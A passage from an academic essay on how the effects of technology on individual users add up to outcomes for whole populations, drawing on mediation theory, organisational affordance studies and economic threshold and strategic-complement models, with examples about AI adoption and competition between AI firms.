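In practice, nobody can follow every connection. Brey points out that actor-network studies usually include only the actors with a direct role in a particular technology, and rarely examine the wider networks that shaped the engineers, companies and politicians among them. Wiebe Bijker's study of the fluorescent lamp, from the neighbouring school of social constructivism, has a related problem. Bijker treated General Electric as a single fixed actor, even though a company is also constructed from many people and things, and explained that the study was about lamps and not General Electric. Brey replies that if researchers may take General Electric as given, they may do the same with a large economic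 pattern. Researchers therefore tend to bring levels back when they decide where to stop following connections.

Following the actors also isn't enough to study structural risk, because it shows only what they did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test requires knowing what would have happened if one of them had acted differently, which even a perfect record of the connections wouldn't show. For example, the record might show that an AI company released a model early after its investors mentioned a rival. To know whether another company would have released a similar model anyway, we would need comparisons with other cases, or a model of how the companies respond to each other.

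### The political criticism

Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher in the critical theory tradition, objects that postphenomenology lacks political awareness. Dameski and colleagues report that he wants more attention to the politics of how people develop and use technology, and suggests changing "human" to "humans" in postphenomenology's basic formula. The plural doesn't explain anything by itself, because a town has many drivers whether or not they affect each other's journeys.

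But the political point matters for aggregation because many individual effects have a common cause, which the plural doesn't capture. If the company behind a navigation app decides to send drivers past shops that pay for the traffic, thousands of journeys change on the same day. The drivers don't have to imitate or even notice each other. A researcher who studied them one at a time might find the same small detour in every case, but would have to look at the company to learn why. Knowing who controls the design may then matter more than knowing how users interact.

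Verbeek responds, again according to Dameski and colleagues, that mediation already has two sides. In micro-processes, technologies shape people's actions and perceptions. In macro-processes, they form social practices and the cultural frameworks through which people interpret the world. This distinction answers the complaint that mediation theory has no place for politics, but it doesn't explain how the micro-processes produce the macro-processes, or whether they do.

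In an earlier exchange, Verbeek criticized the philosopher Pieter Lemmens, who had drawn on Bernard Stiegler and several neo-Marxist writers to argue that digital technologies were enslaving a new class of mental workers and weakening society's capacity to act as a whole. Verbeek objected that Lemmens had applied a ready-made framework to "digital technologies" in general, without examining any of them closely. A macro analysis that does this may not fit what it is meant to explain. As a counterexample, Verbeek cited the use of social media in protests in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia, where the same technologies seemed to open up political activity, though he warned against exaggerating their role.

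Lemmens replied that it was just as unrealistic to study devices without the economic system that produces them, and accused postphenomenologists of saying nothing about capitalism. Lemmens also doubted the counterexample. Jodi Dean, a political theorist who took part in the Occupy protests, credited their success mainly to people physically gathering outside.

Verbeek and Lemmens are each right about the other's weakness. Verbeek's examples show that digital technology has effects other than the harmful ones Lemmens describes, which is a serious problem for a theory about digital technology as a whole. But neither a few protests nor a close study of one protester's phone use can show how social media affect political life on balance. The size of a protest depends partly on how many people each person expects to turn up, and on what the police do. In their exchange, the two philosophers argue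 about whether to begin with the individual user or the whole society, but neither discusses how these factors help turn private messages into a crowd.

### Crowds on a railway platform

Dameski and colleagues come closer to that step than the others because they measured a collective. They add groups and crowds to mediation theory in what they call a mediation triangle. Its corners are the individual, the collective and the object, and technology mediates the relation along each side. They test the idea with data from platform 3 at Utrecht Centraal, a Dutch railway station, where 19 overhead sensors recorded people's positions ten times a second from 2017 to 2020.

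When a train arrives, the people waiting usually form two groups, one on each side of the door, and leave a corridor for passengers getting off. In data from 5,628 boardings, the corridor was narrower when people waiting to board made up a larger share of the passengers at the door. Dameski and colleagues interpret its width as a balance between the pressure of two crowds. The two waiting groups were similar in size at doors about 8 metres from the stairs, but at doors about 20 metres away, the group on the side nearer the stairs was larger.

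They argue that these patterns would be hard to explain by studying individuals, since the passengers were different each time and none of them was trying to make the groups even. This doesn't follow. Suppose that everyone who comes down the stairs joins the nearer group until it has ten people, and then walks round to the other side. If 20 people go to a door, the groups will be ten and ten. If only 12 go to a door farther along, the groups will be ten and two. This invented rule produces the same kind of pattern as in Utrecht, even though nobody following it cares about the balance. Dameski and colleagues offer quite a similar explanation, which is that more people are available to fill both groups near the stairs, while passengers at the farther door come mostly from one side.

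A pattern that nobody intends may therefore still come from individual behaviour. To show that it can't, researchers would have to build a good model of individual passengers and find that it fails to reproduce the crowd. Dameski and colleagues don't do this, though they suggest simulations as future work. They also say they don't consider the individual approach useless in these cases, which is more cautious than some of their earlier statements.

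The study's main achievement is to show that the corridor at the train door changes with the share of passengers who are boarding, which is a property of the crowd and not of any one passenger. Interviews with single passengers could reveal that they felt squeezed or hurried, but not this relationship. It is less clear whether the approach would work for a market. Nineteen sensors can record nearly everything relevant about a crowd at a train door, but rival firms respond to plans, rumours and prices that cameras can't record. Dameski and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't described how crowds and wider political institutions affect each other.

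Other recent work on postphenomenology mostly addresses a different question, whether the school can support criticism of technology. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology* describes disagreement among postphenomenologists about whether and how to use their ideas in political activism. *Beyond the means?* (2025) argues that Ihde and Verbeek undermined their own normative aims by rejecting Martin Heidegger's idea that modern technology has an essence, a way of thinking that turns the whole world into a stock of resources.

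Bringing Heidegger back might give critics firmer grounds for objecting to a technology, but it wouldn't help explain how effects on individual users add up. If one way of thinking already shapes a whole age, there are no separate effects to add. The theory would assume the large-scale result that an argument about structural risk has to establish.

### How much of the charge survives

These theories can deal with collectives to some extent. Mediation theorists have now studied a crowd, and the definition of an affordance doesn't restrict it to one person. Four people can carry a piano that none of them could lift alone, so the piano affords carrying to the group. But we can't infer from the affordance whether four people will turn up at the same time, or whether each will leave the job to the others.

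A narrower criticism still holds. Neither theory contains a rule for getting from effects on individuals to the result for a population, and neither can be used to predict whether the effects will add up, cancel out or set off further changes. Organisational researchers such as Strong and colleagues have tried to supply this missing step for affordances within a single organisation, while philosophers of technology have mostly argued that it is needed.

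Mediation can still affect what happens in a population despite this gap. In the earlier example of the navigation app, the main road went from 20 minutes to 19 and the side street from 15 to 19, assuming that drivers would switch to save any time at all. Suppose instead that they don't care about differences of three minutes or less, and that both travel times change steadily as drivers move. Only 40% as many drivers will then switch, leaving the main road at 19.6 minutes and the side street at 16.6.

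Now suppose that months of watching predicted arrival times make the drivers resent even a short delay. They start switching again until both routes take 19 minutes, so the side street ends up with two and a half times as much extra traffic as before. The increase comes from a change in what drivers care about, since the app's features and the roads are the same. Mediation theory is well suited to detecting this change, which a model with fixed preferences would miss.

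## How organisational researchers add up affordances

Researchers who study computer systems at work have gone further than philosophers in connecting individual affordances to a larger result. The most detailed attempt, *A Theory of Organization-EHR Affordance Actualization* (Strong, Johnson and colleagues, 2014), is based on more than a year of following a medical group in the northeastern United States as it introduced electronic health records. The paper explains how the system's possibilities for individual doctors and nurses become changes in the whole group.

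### From one doctor's notes to a shared archive

The group had about 250 physicians and 1,500 other employees in 25 clinics. The researchers interviewed staff shortly before computers arrived in the exam rooms, about six weeks afterwards, and again after a year. In the first two rounds, they interviewed six physicians at different clinics and, for each physician, a practice manager, a nurse, a medical assistant and a support worker. In the last round, they added four clinics where people had begun to use the system in unexpected ways, which brought the total to 110 interviews.

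The researchers hadn't planned to use affordance theory, but turned to it because employees talked about what the system let them do or stopped them doing, and seldom about its features. They identified eight affordances from the interviews. Some, such as entering patient data, may also exist for one person working alone. Others, such as coordinating a patient's care between clinics or letting one nurse stand in for another, need several people.

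In their account of aggregation, a physician types up a visit, which creates one digital note. When enough physicians do this for enough visits, the group has a digital archive. The archive may then help the group reach long-term goals, such as better care or lower costs. It also makes further affordances usable, such as looking up test results, which is possible only once someone has entered them. Within a few months, some physicians were using the system to check that patients had received the care ordered for them, while others took up to a year to start.

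Affordance theorists do address how effects add up, at least inside an organisation. Strong and colleagues propose three measures for judging whether individual results will form an organisational one: consistency, extent and alignment.

Consistency means that people's actions are compatible, even if they aren't the same. Some physicians typed their notes, some used dictation software, and a few had an assistant type for them. These actions were consistent because they all produced digital notes. But practice managers were trying to standardise the medical assistants' tasks, while physicians asked the assistants to adapt to their individual styles. Assistants who did so made the clinic less standardised.

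Extent is how far people go in actualising an affordance. Many physicians typed their simpler notes but few gave up dictation entirely, so the group still needed a costly transcription service until it bought the speech software. If physicians type 80% of their notes and the service charges by the note, the group saves 80% of the bill. But if the service charges a flat annual fee, the group saves nothing until the last physician stops dictating. The physicians' average progress is the same in both cases, so we would have to read the contract to know how much the group saves.

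Alignment is how well people's actions support the organisation's goals. Managers wanted physicians to send requests to a pool, where any free nurse could pick them up. Some physicians wrote to a nurse they knew instead, to make sure the work met their standards. Suppose two nurses can each answer 30 messages a day, and physicians send 60. If 40 of those go to the nurse they know, ten will wait until the next day, even though the other nurse has time for them. Each physician has a sensible reason for choosing that nurse, but some patients wait longer for an answer.

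Strong and colleagues describe these as measures, but they judged them from interviews without putting numbers on them. They also didn't test whether clinics with more consistent or better aligned staff got better results. They suggest that this system may have succeeded where others had failed because managers responded quickly to complaints. That is plausible, but they studied only one medical group. They acknowledge that how organisational results emerge needs more research. *An Organization-and Process-Based Framework of IT Affordances for the IS Discipline*, a review that examined 220 articles closely, points to a wider shortage of quantitative work on the subject.

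### Shared use and combined use

Consistency covers both people who do the same thing and people who do different things that fit together. The organisational researcher Paul Leonardi separates these cases, as Eshraghian, Hafezieh and Harwood (2015) explain in *Information artefacts in practice*. An individualised affordance is one that a person actualises differently from the rest of the group. A shared affordance is common to all members. A collective affordance is one that members actualise together, to do work that might otherwise be impossible. Leonardi thinks collective affordances are more likely when the work is highly specialised and people use different features of the technology.

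The medical group provides plausible examples of each. One physician made a private template for visits about high blood pressure, which is an individualised affordance. Recording visits in the common database is a shared one. At another clinic, nurses used templates to handle urinary infections, and the physician only had to sign. This is a collective affordance because it needed both the nurse's work and the physician's approval.

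This distinction helps show when multiplying one person's effect by the number of users will fail. If the physician refuses to sign, the nurse's template produces no treatment. Multiplication can also mislead for shared affordances, since a navigation app saves each driver less time once everyone has it. Leonardi's categories describe who uses a technology and whether their uses fit together, but not how one person's use changes another person's payoff.

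### How far the societal level goes

In *Organizational affordances*, Vyas, Chisalita and Dix (2016) propose that affordances exist at three levels: the single user, the organisation or work group, and society. They support the organisational level with two case studies that both show how much an affordance can depend on people other than the user.

In a Dutch government office, young employees entered figures into a budgeting system. They could correct a mistake only by adding an offsetting entry, so every error stayed on record. Managers valued accuracy highly and gave a trophy to whoever made the fewest errors. Staff considered the software clear and efficient, but the people who entered the figures also came to see it as a permanent history of their failures. They found it stressful, tended to avoid it and still made many mistakes. A usability test with one person at a keyboard would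 probably not have revealed these problems.

The other case is an international bank whose head office wanted staff to sell more and spend less time on routine services. Some employees disagreed, and used old software to provide services that the bank no longer allowed. Some branch managers had kept the old software available, officially to give staff time to learn its replacement. People with the same employer may therefore have conflicting goals, and their managers may not all support the same ones.

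The societal level is much less developed. Vyas and colleagues say that stones afford being built into pyramids only to a society with a certain sophistication and type of politics. They also mention light switches, which people learn to use from their culture, and the sign on a public toilet door that shows whether someone is inside. They say organisational and societal effects are "often emergent based on lower level decisions". This is probably true of pyramids, but it doesn't explain how the decisions of a ruler, his officials and thousands of labourers combined to produce one.

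Organisational researchers also treat an affordance as the actual use of a technology, whereas Gibson meant a possibility for action. Their definition is less useful than Gibson's for studying structural risk because it leaves out unused options, such as a weapon that nobody fires.

### Without common goals or a common manager

A study of a larger group can still assume that its members want the same thing. In *Affordance theory perspectives on IT and healthcare organization*, Klecun, Hibberd and Lichtner (2016) propose looking at affordances across a whole field of organisations, because some effects cross the boundaries between them. But they describe these organisations as trying to achieve "a shared goal". That may be reasonable for hospitals that treat the same patients, but it is a poor description of rival companies or hostile states.

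Managers' authority has limits too. Eshraghian and colleagues studied six Iranian organisations that used Western software without support from its suppliers. Local developers made temporary fixes, such as a Persian interface, but the software often crashed, especially when the supplier released an update. A manager could hire better developers or warn the staff, but could not make the supplier delay an update.

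Rival firms, like the two in the earlier game that rushed out untested products, have neither a common goal nor a common manager. We can still measure extent by how many firms rush and how much testing each one drops, since neither measure assumes that the firms agree. But the meaning of "far enough" changes. Physicians in the medical group had gone far enough when the group could cancel its transcription service. Among rivals, the important level may be the one at which other firms change their behaviour, and perhaps no firm wanted to reach it.

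Consistency keeps only part of its meaning when actors compete. Two firms that both rush are doing the same thing, but each harms the other. We can still ask whether one actor's success interferes with another's, as we could with the medical assistants, but the answer now depends on their payoffs, and interference is no longer a mistake for someone to correct. If two navies learn to track each other's submarines, each may succeed by making the other less safe.

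Alignment loses its original meaning because the firms have no common goal for their actions to support. If we use each firm's own goal instead, rushing seems perfectly aligned, even though it leaves both firms worse off. We could also ask whether their actions serve the public's goal of safe products. A regulator might find this useful, but she would learn only that the outcome was bad, not how it came about.

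Without a common manager, each firm still has its own managers who can intervene. In the medical group, managers noticed that physicians were working an extra hour or more a day, and gave them more assistants and better software. Equally attentive managers at a technology company might notice that a rival releases products sooner, and help their staff catch up. Good management could then bring on the worse pattern more quickly. The feedback that Strong and colleagues describe would still operate inside each firm, but nothing in it would make the firms' combined behaviour better for them as a group.

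### Studies of AI at work

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to AI, mostly inside single organisations. Yang, Marrone and Amrollahi (2024), in *Actualising AI Affordances*, followed an Australian professional service firm and identified six mechanisms that connect individual use to results for the firm. Several, such as greater accuracy and efficiency, are also benefits that one employee could notice. Another, conformance enforcement, comes closer to explaining how individual effects add up, since making people follow the same rules is one way to make their work consistent.

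Ma and Klecun (2025), in *Towards a theory of AI affordances actualizing*, studied a conversational AI system that directs patients to the right care in a Chinese hospital. They found that the results of using the system and the affordances it offered influenced each other, and that organisational factors also affected the outcome. Kellogg and Wiesenfeld (2025), in *Generative organizational learning*, studied how an American-style healthcare system learns from language models. According to NYU Stern, they found that the models can greatly expand learning and innovation, but only alongside suitable structures, processes and skills. Both findings fit the medical group's experience that giving people a tool is only the first step.

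The problem of extent has come up again with AI scribes, which hospitals now use to listen to consultations and draft the notes. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an article on the Cleveland Clinic, mentions evidence that some benefits increase with the share of eligible visits in which clinicians use the tool. *The MediVoice implementation journey* describes another scribe, which nurses and allied health staff adopted more readily than physicians did. The number of staff with access would therefore be a poor guide to a scribe's effect on a hospital.

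Hoang, Leong and Jeon (2025), in *Actualizing Affordances of Artificial Intelligence in Creative Industries*, interviewed people at South Korean gaming and webcomics companies. AI made work more efficient and allowed new creative outputs, but also led to deskilling, resistance and worries about authenticity. Deskilling might matter more across an industry than within one company. A studio whose artists can no longer draw a difficult scene could hire someone who can, unless every other studio's artists have lost the same skill.

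*The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, a randomised experiment outside actualisation theory, provides the best evidence of a change beyond the individual. It covered 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm, where some teams received an AI assistant with knowledge of the firm. After three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks than those without it. Technical specialists gained more as sources of knowledge, while sales staff gained most in the number of projects they carried out.

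Because teams got the assistant at random, this is good evidence that it changed how people worked together. It is weaker evidence about the firm's total output. Suppose everyone would have completed 10 projects without the assistant. If employees who have it complete 12, partly by taking work from colleagues without it, who then complete 8, the experiment will show a difference of four projects per person, even though the firm's total won't have changed if the groups are the same size.

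Some writers on management skip this problem. *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage (2026)* states the link in one sentence: "Individual productivity gains aggregate to process improvements". It cites gains of 30% to 40% on writing and coding tasks and says it expects that these can accumulate across employees. They can, but if programmers write code 40% faster and the people who check it work no faster than before, much of the extra code will wait to be checked. The paper is more careful about competition, and argues that access to AI won't give a firm a lasting advantage when its rivals have access too.

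*From opportunity to advantage (2026)* also considers rivals. It examines how generative AI affordances connect a firm's technological opportunism, roughly its readiness to seize new technology, with competitive advantage. More intense competition strengthened this connection for the affordance of creating things, but not for those of collaboration or organisational memory. The paper treats competition as a condition surrounding each firm, so the result doesn't show what happens when rivals respond. Competitive advantage is also particularly hard to add up, because the firms in an industry can't all be ahead of one another.

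## The economic answer: choices that depend on other people's choices

Economists work out how each actor's best choice depends on what the others choose, then look for a set of choices in which each is best given the rest. Studies of a single firm, by contrast, usually treat its rivals' behavior as fixed. The economic approach gives a rule for getting from effects on single actors to their combined effect, a step that affordance and mediation theory leave out, though the rule needs information that can be hard to get.

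### Heilbroner's question

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord, and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner tried to work out how a mill could produce a particular kind of society.

Part of Heilbroner's answer was that each technology needs a certain kind of workforce. Craftsmen could work at home and choose their own hours, but a steam-mill needed people in the factory whenever the engine was running, and managers to coordinate them. These needs don't determine the economic system, though. The Soviet Union's machines resembled those of old-fashioned capitalism, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager rather than the industrial capitalist. He called his position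 "soft determinism", a phrase from William James.

The needs of a steam-mill explain what happens inside it, but not why enough owners would install steam engines to change a whole country. Heilbroner explained that through incentives. Labour-saving machines don't spread easily where labour is cheap. Manufacturers in France and then England tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method didn't spread because neither governments nor markets rewarded it. It succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive, there were no guild traditions and the government supported the method.

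In a 1994 rejoinder, Heilbroner argued that machines shape history mainly through people's pursuit of economic gain, since a new machine changes what is profitable and people adjust. Assimakopoulos (2022), in *Technological Determinism*, reads the rejoinder as a heuristic for how machines make history in a specific context and not by themselves. According to *Rationality and Ideology in Economics* (2004), Heilbroner thought that the kind of rationality economists assume is specific to capitalism. If so, this economic link should be weaker wherever people care less about profit, perhaps including a ministry of defence.

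Knowing that people pursue gain doesn't tell us what they will do together. If one mill owner installs a steam engine, the price of cloth hardly changes and she keeps the savings. If every owner installs one, cloth becomes cheaper and much of the savings goes to buyers. Each owner's profit from the engine therefore depends on how many others have one.

### Affordances as options, costs and information

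Economists can represent an affordance as a new option, a lower cost or better information. For example, a small importer who can't read Chinese might start using a translation model. If she had no translator before, writing to a Chinese factory is a new option. If she used to pay someone $200 a letter, the model lowers her costs. It may also let her read what other buyers have written about the factory, which could persuade her not to order anything.

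This translation keeps the main insight of affordance theory, that the same object offers different things to different actors, because each actor can have its own options, costs and information. It also explains why an affordance may have no effect on behaviour. Suppose 100 firms would each lose money by automating a task, with losses spread evenly between zero and $100,000. A tool that saves each firm $10,000 makes automation pay for about ten of them. If every firm would instead lose $11,000, the same tool would change nobody's decision, and if every firm would lose $9,000, it would change everybody's. So even when firms ignore each other, we can't predict the result from their average situation alone.

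A new option can also make the actor who has it worse off if others react to it. In Schelling's example, a country would be safer if it could not launch a surprise attack.

### Granovetter's crowd

The best-known model of choices that depend on other people's choices comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. His *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before she joins in. Her benefits begin to exceed her costs at that number because the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

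In Granovetter's first crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else joins. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

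In general, let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below *r*. If a share *r* of the crowd is rioting now, *F*(*r*) will be rioting at the next step. The process stops at an equilibrium, where *r* = *F*(*r*).

Suppose a new affordance, an app that shows where the police are, lowers everyone's threshold by one (the person at 0 stays there). In the second crowd, the number of rioters rises from one to 100. In the first crowd, the app has no effect because everybody was already rioting. If a researcher tested the app in the second crowd by giving it to one person at a time, resetting the crowd after each trial, nothing would change in 98 of the 100 trials, so most of the single-user evidence would suggest that the app is harmless. In the other two trials, the app would go to someone with a threshold of 2, who would become the second rioter, and everyone else would follow.

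Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds follow a bell curve, so the effect isn't limited to evenly spaced thresholds. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the spread around it. As the standard deviation rose to about 12.2, the number of rioters increased gradually to about six. Just above that level, it jumped to nearly 100. He could explain the jump mathematically but admitted that he could find no obvious sociological reason for it.

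The bell curve can also produce more than one equilibrium. With the same average and a standard deviation of 10, about one person riots if nobody is rioting at the start. But if people can leave as well as join, and an outside event briefly brings in 13 rioters, they drift away again, but if it brings in 15, everyone else eventually joins. The tipping point is a little above 14, and beyond it the riot continues even after the outside event ends. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits Schelling with the finding that several equilibria may exist in models like this, which he applied to jaywalking, bank runs and attendance at faculty seminars.

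Granovetter himself showed, though, that his first crowd is a fragile example. He had assumed that everyone reacts equally to everyone else. When he ran computer simulations in which people paid more attention to their friends, the most common result for that crowd was a single rioter. Chance matters too. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city with the same spread of thresholds, about half of them will have at most one rioter, so two cities with identical populations could have very different histories.

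Granovetter suggested that his model might help explain a finding by the sociologist Seymour Spilerman. Spilerman had found that the size of a city's Black population was the best predictor of how many racial disorders it had in the 1960s, and that other local conditions hardly mattered. If each street incident has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, but a city with ten incidents has only a 35% chance. This fits Spilerman's result, but many other explanations would fit it too, and Granovetter didn't measure anyone's threshold. His model is strong evidence that small differences can have large effects, but it provides very little evidence about how often this happens.

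### Complements, substitutes and the multiplier

Thresholds suit decisions with two options, such as joining or staying out. For decisions about how much to do, economists often start with a simpler model. Consider job applicants who get an AI tool that writes cover letters. Let *x* be the number of extra applications that one of them sends each month, and *X* the average number of extra applications that everyone sends. Her payoff is

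*ax* + *bxX* − *x*²/2.

Here *a* is the direct appeal of sending more now that it is easier, and *b* is the effect of other people's applications on the value of sending her own. The last term makes each further application more tiresome than the one before. Her payoff is highest when *x* = *a* + *bX*. If all applicants are alike, *x* and *X* are the same in equilibrium, so

*X* = *a*/(1 − *b*).

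Suppose the direct effect, *a*, is 10. If *b* is 0.5, each applicant first sends 10 more applications, then five more because the others sent 10, then 2.5 more because of those five, and so on, for a total of 20. If *b* is −0.5, each applicant sends five fewer in the second round and 2.5 more in the third, and the total settles at about 6.7. Economists call the factor 1/(1 − *b*) the social multiplier, which is 2 in the first case and two thirds in the second.

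Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer named these two cases in 1985. Actions are strategic complements if the others want to do more when one actor does more, so that *b* is positive, and strategic substitutes if the others want to do less. In the first version of the earlier game between two firms, *b* was in effect zero, because a firm's incentive to rush was the same whatever its rival did.

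The model also shows how a good experiment can miss the wider effect. The table gives the number of extra applications each person sends.

| Who has the tool | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0 | *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant among thousands | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half of them: those with it | 15 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Half of them: those without it | 5 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Everyone | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |

If researchers give the tool to a random half of the applicants and compare the two halves, they will find a difference of 10 in every column. This is the correct direct effect, but they can't use it to tell whether giving everyone the tool would produce 20 extra applications per applicant or fewer than seven.

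Small errors in *b* matter most when *b* is close to 1. A value of 0.8 turns a direct effect of 10 into 50, and 0.9 turns it into 100. At 1 or above, each round adds at least as many applications as the last, so the total keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it, such as employers closing their websites. Below 1, the model has no tipping point, because tipping requires responses that are weak in some ranges and strong in others, as in Granovetter's crowd.

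Even the sign of *b* can be hard to guess. Suppose an applicant wants at least one job offer and has already sent ten applications. An eleventh will help her only if the first ten all fail. If each has a 20% chance of success, the eleventh raises her chance of an offer by 2.1 percentage points. If other people's applications crowd the market and cut the chance to 10%, the eleventh adds 3.5 points, because the first ten are now more likely to fail. This gives her more reason to send it, so applications are complements for her. But for someone whose chance falls from 2% to 1%, the value of an eleventh application drops from 1.6 points to 0.9, which gives them less reason to send it. The same tool could therefore make strong candidates apply more and weak candidates apply less.

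### When the direction of change is predictable

Economists can sometimes predict the direction of a change without knowing its size. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved the main results in a 1990 article on games with strategic complements. Their theorem applies if actions are complements and a new technology makes each player want to do at least as much as before, whatever the others do. The game may have several equilibria, but it will have a lowest and a highest, and the technology can't reduce either. The players don't have to be alike, and their responses don't have to be linear.

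This is a strong result for arguments about structural risk, because people often know roughly which direction an incentive pushes even when they can't measure it. If AI makes it cheaper for every company to release products early, and each early release makes the others want to release earlier, the theorem implies that competition won't cancel the effect. It doesn't determine which equilibrium the industry will reach, or whether the change will be large enough to matter.

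Milgrom and Roberts also showed that if each player is worse off when the others do more, the lowest equilibrium is best for every player. Companies that harm each other by releasing early would all prefer the slowest equilibrium, though a company that slowed down alone would be worse off. Because this ranking compares equilibria under the same technology, we can't use it to tell whether the companies were better off before AI made early release cheaper. They also gain from the lower costs.

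With substitutes, there is no such general guarantee. Suppose an AI tool lets people who run automated accounts on a website publish ten more posts a day, and human users are annoyed enough to publish two fewer posts for each extra automated one. The total falls by ten posts a day, even though the tool made posting easier for some users and harder for none. When actors differ, anyone who claims that a technology will increase some activity needs to argue who will cut back and by how much.

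### Rational people and badly behaved markets

In most markets people respond to prices and may not know what any other buyer is doing. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, classical and neoclassical economists explain the economy as a whole through a "blind mechanical interaction" of households, businesses, trade unions and government organisations. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that a market need not behave consistently even if every household in it does.

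In a small example of the problem, a village's growers own 100 bottles of wine and its cheesemakers own 100 cheeses. Growers always consume three bottles with each cheese, and cheesemakers always consume three cheeses with each bottle. When a bottle costs the same as a cheese, growers want 75 bottles and cheesemakers want 25, which matches the supply. If the price of wine doubles, the cheesemakers cut back to 20 bottles. But the growers' wine is now worth twice as much, and they spend part of their new wealth on more wine, so they want about 86 bottles. Total demand rises from 100 to about 106 bottles, and the shortage would tend to push the price even higher.

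Everybody in the village is rational and has simple, fixed tastes, but the market behaves oddly because a price change also moves wealth from one group to another. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that, if there are enough different consumers, almost any pattern of total demand is possible at prices that aren't close to zero. People's spending still has to match their incomes, only relative prices matter, and demand can't jump, but the consumers' rationality restricts total demand in hardly any other way. A market may have several equilibria, and none of them has to be stable.

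AI could well move wealth between groups on a large scale. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the risks of incremental AI development, describes an extreme case that Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider, in which AI replaces human labour and multiplies so quickly that people can no longer afford basic necessities. Studying how a household responds to cheaper AI services would be a poor way to predict this outcome, because such a study would normally hold the household's income constant.

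The theorems show what can happen, though, and they may depend on unusual consumers. In *Market Demand* (1994), the economist Werner Hildenbrand used household budget data to argue that the way spending varies across real households tends to make total demand fall as prices rise. This is a good reply to the theorems when a price change leaves incomes alone, but it doesn't apply to the village, where the whole problem came from the growers' income.

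Many economists avoided the difficulty by treating an entire population as one "representative" consumer or firm. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), Alan Kirman argued that such an agent may respond to a policy differently from the people it stands for. It may even prefer one of two situations when every real person prefers the other, so its preferences don't reliably show whether people are better off.

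Granovetter's first crowd illustrates the same point. If all 100 people had the crowd's average threshold, 49.5, they would do nothing. Many accounts of AI risk also use a representative agent, such as "the lab" or "the user". An argument about how "the lab" will behave under competition holds only if the differences between labs don't matter, but a single unusual lab might decide the result.

### Preferences that change

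The models so far don't allow a technology to change what people want. Granovetter writes that he starts with preferences and leaves their origin to others. Monthly Review, a socialist magazine, describes the individual of neoclassical economics as an automaton that picks a new best position whenever the data change, and quotes the economist Thorstein Veblen's phrase for it, a "lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". Mediation theorists object more specifically that using a technology can change these preferences, as with the driver who came to resent a three-minute delay.

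Economists have two main replies. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like a change of taste is a build-up of skill or experience. For example, someone who listens to a lot of music learns to hear more in it and gets more from each hour of listening, but her underlying wish for enjoyment stays the same. Other economists model preferences as changing. In the work of Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, parents try to pass on their own values, children may pick up different ones from the people around them, and the mix of values in the population changes from one generation to the next.

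Habits are easy to add to the model of job applicants. Suppose that for each monthly application a person is used to sending, she wants to send another 0.2. If only one applicant has the tool, she starts by sending 10 extra applications a month and gradually rises to 12.5. If everyone has the tool and *b* is 0.5, each person ends up sending 10/(1 − 0.5 − 0.2), or about 33, extra applications, compared with 20 without the habit. The habit adds 2.5 applications for a lone user but more than 13 per person when everyone has the tool, because each applicant's habit also affects the others. The fixed-preference objection is right about many existing models, but economic models can include changing preferences.

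Economists still have to find out that a habit exists and how strong it is before they can add it to a model. Mediation theorists' close studies of users could help with both.

Changing preferences also make it harder to decide whether an outcome is bad, because economists usually judge an outcome by what the people in it want. The driver's detour down the side street is worth the trouble only by her new standards. If applicants come to see 40 applications a month as normal, they may not complain about a job market that they would once have found absurd. Anyone who claims that they are worse off has to say which preferences should count, or defend a standard that doesn't depend on preferences, and the models can't settle that choice.

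### How much of the gap economists close

Economists fill the aggregation gap by deduction. Given a list of the actors, their options, their payoffs and who responds to whom, they can often calculate what the population will do, or at least which outcomes are stable. However, *On the limits of economic prediction* shows that a prediction about a market is deduced from a premise about how entrepreneurs maximise, so it is only as reliable as that premise.

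We mostly lack the information needed to do this calculation for AI. To claim that AI will set off some kind of spiral is to claim that *b* is positive and fairly large, but *b* is hard to infer from behaviour. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski showed that when members of a group act alike, we may not be able to tell from the group's average behaviour alone whether they influence each other or face the same conditions. Experiments that give a tool to some whole towns or industries and not to others can help, because they allow people to react to each other.

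I expect claims about direction to be the most reliable, particularly where there is good reason to think actions are complements. Claims about size require an estimate of the multiplier, and predictions of a tipping point require detailed knowledge of how actors differ, which is rarely available in advance. That knowledge should be easiest to gather for large groups such as job applicants or drivers, since researchers can observe thousands of them. By contrast, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and one with an unusual threshold could change what all the others do.

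## Rivalry between firms and between states

A race to build advanced AI may involve only three companies or two countries, so researchers can't observe thousands of competitors to learn how they respond to each other. Game theorists instead assume what each competitor wants and calculate what they will all do. They represent an affordance, such as the ability to release a system sooner by testing it less, as a quantity in the calculation.

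### Racing to the Precipice

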